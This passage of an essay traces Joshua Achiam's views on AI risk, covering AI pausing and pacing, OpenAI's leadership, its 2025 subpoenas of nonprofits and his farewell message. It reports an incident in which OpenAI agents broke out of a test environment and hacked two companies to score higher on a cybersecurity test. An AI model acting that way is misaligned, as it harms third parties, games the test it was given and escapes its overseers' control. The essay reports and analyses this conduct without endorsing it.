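Achiam was also impatient with people who saw no danger at all. On 25 April 2023 he agreed with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the best-known sceptics of existential risk, that a hard take-off was extremely unlikely, and said he thought it was "largely ruled out on physical grounds". But he said that calling it utterly impossible was about the "least genre-savvy thing you can do", meaning that LeCun sounded like the character in a disaster film who insists that nothing can go wrong.

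The difference between "extremely unlikely" and "impossible" matters for policy even though the probabilities are close, because there is no reason to guard against something impossible. Achiam added that people should reduce existential risk and that the "vulnerable world hypothesis" seemed true. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization very likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing dangerous acts. Bostrom considered far-reaching surveillance and global governance as possible remedies. Anyone who accepts the hypothesis therefore has a reason to want strong international controls of some kind, even if Yudkowsky's version goes too far.

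In June 2023 Achiam objected to people trading arguments for and against x-risk. He wanted them to discuss how likely particular scenarios were, because they could not know for certain whether any of them would happen. In August he wrote that *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with his AI operating system, was the only AI movie that predicts the future correctly. He described its world as one where fairly ordinary alignment methods work well enough to avoid doom, but the AIs come to want their own lives and part ways with people.

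Mowshowitz replied that such a world holds together only because the screenwriter needs it to. He saw no reason that humans would remain unharmed while many powerful AIs competed, and he worried that Achiam's optimism depended on assuming they would. When another user suggested that the film succeeds mainly at predicting humans, Achiam agreed "1000%". That makes his claim about the film more plausible but much less useful for forecasting what AIs will do.

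Achiam made his firmest statement against complacency on 23 March 2024, when he wrote that the debate had swung "a little too far" towards the view that everything was fine. He said that "total doomerism" was baseless and its arguments generally poor, but that unconcerned optimism was "jarring and indefensible" and optimism based on LeCun's authority was worse.

In the available record, Achiam criticizes complacency but does not make a sustained argument against accelerationists. Complacency and accelerationism overlap, but an accelerationist can admit that AI might cause a catastrophe and still want AI developed sooner, because during a delay people would die whom better medicine could have saved. Achiam does not address that argument in his remarks about LeCun.

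### A pause, or the means to slow down

On 20 July 2026, in his last weeks as OpenAI's chief futurist, Achiam returned to the idea of stopping AI development. He wrote that people who want a pause lack a clear thesis about how they would use the extra time, and proposed an effort to forecast technology in every field. Such forecasts could show which dangers are close enough to justify a pause, but they would be hard to get right, as his own 2022 estimate for AGI suggests.

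A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2023 essay had made a sharper version of the complaint, arguing that researchers would learn almost nothing during a 30-year ban because they would have no advanced systems to study. Achiam wrote in August 2022, and again in March 2024, that there was no clear distinction yet between alignment work and work that makes AI more capable. If so, a pause in capabilities research would also stop much of the safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the distinction is mostly clear, although he agrees that most current alignment work also improves capabilities.

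The next day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They did it to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to strengthen its defences.

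On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026) prints the full text. The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace. They did not ask for a pause or any immediate change of speed. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes the tools as a way to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary".

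Achiam was one of 1,134 signatories, 330 of them from OpenAI, listed in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatures and comments that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day. He was also one of the 70 who added a public comment. He wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated AI research was the right thing to pace or the only one. He thought the idea was "worth serious consideration" but hoped that the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". He ended by saying that many frontier capabilities are dual use, meaning they can be used for harm as well as good, "in a way that may justify pacing at this point".

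The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) reported only Achiam's reservations and left out that last sentence, which makes him sound more reluctant than he was. He went further than the letter in one respect, because he thought slowing down might already be justified. His main reason was what people could do with AI, while the signatories worried mainly that it would improve itself too fast. That fits his long-held view that accidents and human malice are more plausible routes to disaster than a hostile AI.

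OpenAI endorsed the letter, and its chief scientist and chief research officer both signed it, so Achiam's signature was not a protest against his employer. His comment does not mention the hacking incident, so the eight-day gap between his two statements does not prove that the incident changed his mind. The statements are also compatible, because a person can think that pause advocates have no plan and still want governments to be able to slow AI down. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, gave the best reason for wanting this in her own comment on the letter: nobody can safely invent the tools for it in the middle of a crisis.

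The letter does little to answer Achiam's objection. It lists three uses for extra time, which are dealing with emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, thought the statement far too mild and asked how oversight would solve the problem. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and signed the letter, also found the list a little vague. He offered a longer one, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026). He would spend the time on better methods for seeing what happens inside models, well-funded outside auditors, detailed investigations of incidents, automated alignment research, stronger means of controlling AI systems, and defences against biological attack.

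Thomas's list shows that people who want to slow down do have uses for the time, but it is not quite the thesis Achiam asked for, because it gives no way to tell when the work is done. A proposal from the AI Futures Project, which Mowshowitz discusses, comes closer. Developers would have to produce a safety case, a documented argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough, before they went ahead. The delay would last until they had made that case. This is close to what Achiam wanted in 2021, when he called for hazard analyses that outsiders could read and check.

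## Posts about OpenAI's leadership, its subpoenas and Anthropic

Achiam wanted AI companies to publish safety analyses that outsiders could check, but he relied partly on private conversations when he defended Sam Altman's safety record. In a thread of 25 posts on 24 November 2023, he called that record "far from perfect" but much better than the likely alternatives, and some of his main evidence came from those conversations. A week earlier, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave, including Achiam, who was still a researcher without a leadership title. Altman returned within days.

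He disclosed at the start that he worked for OpenAI and had "financial upside" from it, and he invited readers to take his thoughts with a grain of salt. He did not say how much, but Lopatto reported that Achiam had sold shares for more than $10 million by the time of the *Musk v. Altman* trial in 2026.

### Altman's candour and the board's reasons

Achiam wrote that Altman had been "fully candid" with him, but said he had not heard Altman's conversations with other people. His theory was that some of them felt deceived because Altman understands people's positions well enough to talk about them fluently, and they mistake this for a promise to act. Achiam wrote that when Altman says he agrees in principle, he means only that he agrees in principle.

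Achiam at first took seriously the possibility that the board knew something he didn't. Within a week he decided that the firing was about "longstanding philosophical, personal, and political issues" rather than any single event, and that the board had made no case for its decision.

Achiam was right that no single event led to Altman's removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, testified that the board had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior", according to Fortune (2026). But she said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight. That is close to the reason the board gave in 2023, whereas Achiam had given a list of quarrels instead. He had a better point about evidence, because the board had published none.

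At the OpenAI trial, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying" when he was chief scientist. He later signed the letter for Altman's return, but said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed, so at least his signature did not express confidence in Altman's honesty. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the board had heard of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Mira Murati, the former chief technical officer, said that Altman told one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person", and was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

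Altman's explanation in court resembled Achiam's theory. Wang reports that he said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the board. Misunderstandings could explain part of Murati's complaint, because if Altman spoke sympathetically to two people who disagreed, each could leave thinking he was on their side. They are a poor explanation for Sutskever's complaint, because he had worked with Altman for about eight years and had plenty of time to learn how he talks.

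Achiam had also praised Altman for using words precisely. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked about Altman's 2023 testimony to the US Senate, in which Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI but did not mention an indirect interest, according to The Mendocino Voice. The testimony shows the limits of that praise, because a precise statement can be true and still leave out what the listener wanted to know.

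The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so it made no finding on Altman's honesty. Murati and Sutskever's accounts call for some caution because both have founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Still, four people who had worked with Altman at the top of the organization gave broadly similar accounts under oath. Achiam's account of his own conversations can also be true. A chief executive has less reason to mislead a researcher with no power over him than to mislead directors who can dismiss him, so Achiam was poorly placed to judge the board's complaint.

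### Safety as a negotiation

Achiam also wrote in the thread about how he had changed his mind on selling AI. In 2019 he was a "strong 'No'" in any discussion of future commercialization. He feared what the incentives would do to the company, and thought AGI needed extensive work to reduce its risks before anyone used it for almost anything. He wanted pure scientific research, with substantial public input on how people would use and govern the results. But he had no real answer to the problem of only a few people understanding the technology when everyone needed a say in it. In 2020 he told Altman, in front of colleagues, that releasing something was a terrible idea. Altman asked for his advice, and Achiam thought a normal chief executive would have fired him.

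The experience of releasing products changed his mind. He thought OpenAI had learned a great deal about safety from ChatGPT and from its API, the service through which other companies use its models. He also thought the releases had made the public aware of AGI, so that people could "negotiate about" the changes it would bring. This led him to define safety as "a negotiation between stakeholders about acceptable risk." He added that everyone affected is a stakeholder, but that people can take part only if they are aware and engaged. He also said there is no single level of risk below which everything is safe.

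The last point is standard in engineering. Every bridge has some chance of collapse, and somebody has to decide what chance is low enough. This becomes a problem when people who bear the risk have no part in the decision.

Suppose a chemical company, its workers and the nearest town agree to accept a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a toxic leak, but nobody has asked a village downriver, which would get most of the poison. Achiam counts everyone affected, which avoids the absurd result that the plant becomes safe when the others sign, even though the villagers are in as much danger as before. By his definition the negotiation is unfinished, but he does not say whether the plant may run in the meantime. The company can go ahead without a deal, an ability that gives any party a large advantage in a negotiation.

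OpenAI was in the company's position when it released ChatGPT. Achiam defended the release as the way the villagers find out that there is a plant. That defence is reasonable for harms that start small and that a company can undo by withdrawing the product, but not for extinction or a permanent loss of control, because nobody could renegotiate afterwards. Children and future generations, who have the most to lose, can't take part in the negotiation at all.

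Achiam inferred from everyday use of the products that the public broadly considered them safe enough for many tasks. This modest claim was probably correct, but using a chatbot to write a letter does not mean accepting the risks of building AGI. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes a much stronger claim in the opposite direction, predicting that the public would probably end the whole endeavour if it had a vote. The article cites a 2026 Pew study in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and only 10% were more excited than concerned. The study did not include a question about a ban, and people who are concerned about AI would not necessarily vote for one.

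The definition also treats how large a risk is and whether people accept it as one question. Talking can settle only whether people accept it. To judge how large it is, the negotiators need the sort of hazard analysis that Achiam had called for in 2021, from people they can trust. The dispute over Altman's candour therefore bears on risk assessment as well as personnel.

### The subpoenas of 2025

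By 2025 several nonprofits were trying to join the negotiation by campaigning against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit business, or for laws that would bind it. One of them, Encode, had three full-time employees and worked on SB 53, a California bill. The bill requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Encode was not a party to Musk's lawsuit, but it had advised the court in an amicus brief that supported some of his arguments against the restructuring.

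In August OpenAI used that lawsuit to subpoena documents from Encode and, separately, from its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin waited until Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53 before telling most of the story, which he published on 10 October. Goldman (2025) reported the dispute that day in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill, including those with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it.

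Achiam, then head of mission alignment, replied the same day in a personal capacity. Mowshowitz reproduces the thread in *OpenAI #15*. Achiam began "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career" and said that what Calvin described "doesn't seem great". He commended Calvin for speaking up. He thought OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to "put the little guy in our crosshairs", and that it must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

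Achiam conceded several points to OpenAI, his employer. He said that Musk was "certainly out to get us" and had extensive reach, and that OpenAI had a rational interest in AI regulation and the expertise to help with it. He also said he would not work there if its commitment to good were not sincere. He declined to give an opinion on SB 53 itself, but said that whistleblower protections were important.

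Achiam compared the episode with what he considered OpenAI's worst crisis so far, the 2024 controversy over its exit agreements. The company had told departing employees they could lose equity they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticize it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, exposed the practice, and OpenAI dropped it. Achiam called him "genuinely heroic". He thought power goes wrong through "many small choices that are all borderline but get no pushback", and offered his thread as pushback.

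Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded for the company that subpoenas were a routine way to gather facts, and that Encode had invited questions by siding with Musk without fully disclosing its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the group. Kwon said the process server had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time, so the visit should not have been a surprise. He also denied that SB 53 was the target, saying OpenAI "did not oppose" the bill and had only suggested ways to harmonize it with other standards.

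That last defence is weak, because the harmonization OpenAI proposed would have let it satisfy the California law largely through commitments it had already made. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had joined the European Union's AI code of practice. In the same statement, Kwon said that OpenAI had been one of the first to sign the European code and that it tested its models with the federal government's AI centre.

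Kwon also published the nine requests. Several were about Musk, and OpenAI had a legitimate claim to some of that material because it had countersued him for harassment. Others were much broader. The fifth covered every source of Encode's funding, with amounts and dates, and the sixth covered all documents about OpenAI's governance or any change to it. The seventh covered everything about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI, whether or not Musk was involved. Kwon replied to critics that "all documents" is standard opening language, which lawyers on both sides then negotiate down. That is often true, but Encode, a three-person nonprofit, needed a lawyer to negotiate and found one who worked for free.

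Kwon's explanation was less plausible in the case of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Neither he nor his group had taken part in the lawsuit, but OpenAI subpoenaed both in August. Johnston wrote that if the company had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Instead, it had demanded what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that the group's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 in the previous year.

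Kwon answered that the Midas Project was one of several groups, some of them "suddenly newly formed", that had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Johnston retorted that it was 19 months old, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*. That would date it to about March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first suit, so his reply does not refute Kwon's point about timing, though Kwon had little evidence beyond that. Another of OpenAI's suspicions arose because the chair of one critical group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The elderly owners explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

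Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring, compared four of the subpoenaed groups. All four had campaigned against the restructuring. Only Encode had filed a brief in the case, and that brief already included information about its funding. By mid-October, at least seven nonprofits had reported subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

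Richard Ngo, who had left OpenAI by then, considered it "extremely hyperbolic" to call the subpoenas a scorched-earth tactic. The journalist Timothy Lee, who had used the phrase, replied that he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving like this. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Mowshowitz would have made much less of the affair if Kwon had given that explanation and apologized.

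### What became of the subpoenas

OpenAI seems to have got very little from the two groups. Encode objected in writing and handed over nothing, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Under US federal rules, such an objection suspends the duty to produce documents until the other side obtains a court order. Johnston also did not hand over everything OpenAI had asked for.

In August a magistrate judge said the court was reconsidering how much evidence-gathering to allow, "having seen the scope" of what OpenAI was attempting. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that the judge also blocked further inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the company and any part Meta had played in it, ruling that they must wait. In October Kwon wrote that "discovery is now closed, and that's that". Musk lost in May 2026 and said he would appeal. Appeal courts normally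 work from the evidence already gathered, so the subpoenas are unlikely to resume unless an appeal court sends the case back.

The subpoenas still harmed the groups. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one gave the dispute as its reason. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October.

Achiam's thread took some courage, and Mowshowitz, who often disagrees with him, said people owed him "a large debt of gratitude". The thread had no visible effect on OpenAI's position. Achiam had trusted the company to respond to criticism because it admitted and corrected a mistake in 2024, but this time a senior executive twice defended its conduct. OpenAI disbanded Achiam's team about four months later, though no public evidence connects that decision to his thread.

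### Anthropic's "machine God" and OpenAI's tools

On 8 June 2026 Achiam, by then OpenAI's chief futurist, contrasted Anthropic's supposed wish to build a "machine God" with OpenAI's aim of building tools for humanity. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on the character of its Claude models, replied that this was a false choice.

The two companies' published principles differ in roughly the direction Achiam suggested. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* quotes passages from Anthropic's constitution for Claude that encourage the model to think of its values "as its own" and let it act "like a conscientious objector" when instructions conflict with them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in a chain of command. It tells the model not to pursue any further goals for their own sake and specifically rules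 out acting as an enforcer of morality.

But a conscientious objector only refuses to take part, which is different from ruling. The constitution also tells Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and not to resist correction by deception or sabotage. OpenAI's models also refuse some requests, however much the user wants them carried out. Askell was right that nobody has to choose between a god and a tool. Both companies are trying to build something useful to people that has limits, but they disagree about how far those limits should come from the model's own judgement.

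Achiam's contrast also flatters OpenAI. In July Altman said that the company was "close to creating a genie that can grant any wish", a remark that Mowshowitz passes on with some sarcasm in *AI #179 Part 2*. Truthdig uses "Machine God" for what the leaders of AI companies in general believe they are building. A perfectly obedient tool also has a danger that Achiam himself described in 2022, when he worried about a helpful AGI that assists people with something catastrophic because they asked. A model with values of its own might refuse. Still, his remark contains a fair objection to Anthropic's approach, because a private company wrote those values and most of the people they will affect had no say in them.

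### The closing message

Achiam took up that problem on his last day at OpenAI, at the end of July 2026, in a message to all staff that he also published. He wrote that the company and its foundation would have power "like the power of a state" and needed more accountability than an ordinary business. He urged OpenAI to become steadily more democratic and "more beholden to the consent of the governed", so that all of humanity would eventually have some way to weigh in. He admitted that there was "no roadmap" for this. He had also lacked an answer in 2019, before OpenAI released its products to much of the world.

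He also asked his colleagues not to let the wealthy and powerful distract them from people in poverty. The day before, he had made a large donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people in Africa and the United States, and he encouraged others to consider giving.

Achiam's passage on risk took its title, "Risk Is Our Business", from a speech by Captain Kirk in *Star Trek*. He wrote that risk is inseparable from progress and no reason to turn away from progress, but that people must manage it actively and that keeping humanity safe would take extraordinary effort. His choice between progress and safety was "definitively 'both'". The speech suits his point about consent better than his point about risk, because Kirk gives it to officers who chose to serve on a starship, tells them they may dissent without prejudice, and asks whether anyone votes no.

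"Both" also doesn't help when the two conflict, for instance when a safety team needs six more months and a competitor is about to release. Achiam had addressed that conflict a few days earlier, when he wrote that the dual-use capabilities of frontier models might justify pacing their development. The message to staff did not mention this.

Mowshowitz printed the message in full and thought that what it said was excellent, but he was disappointed that it ignored or played down the most important existential risks. The complaint is fair. Achiam said that some risks would come directly from AI and "many others" from sciences that AI speeds up, which is consistent with what he had argued since 2022. He did not mention extinction or the possibility of people losing control of AI, although OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment that month. In 2023 he had praised Altman for neither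 overplaying nor underplaying existential risk in public, and by that standard his farewell underplayed it.
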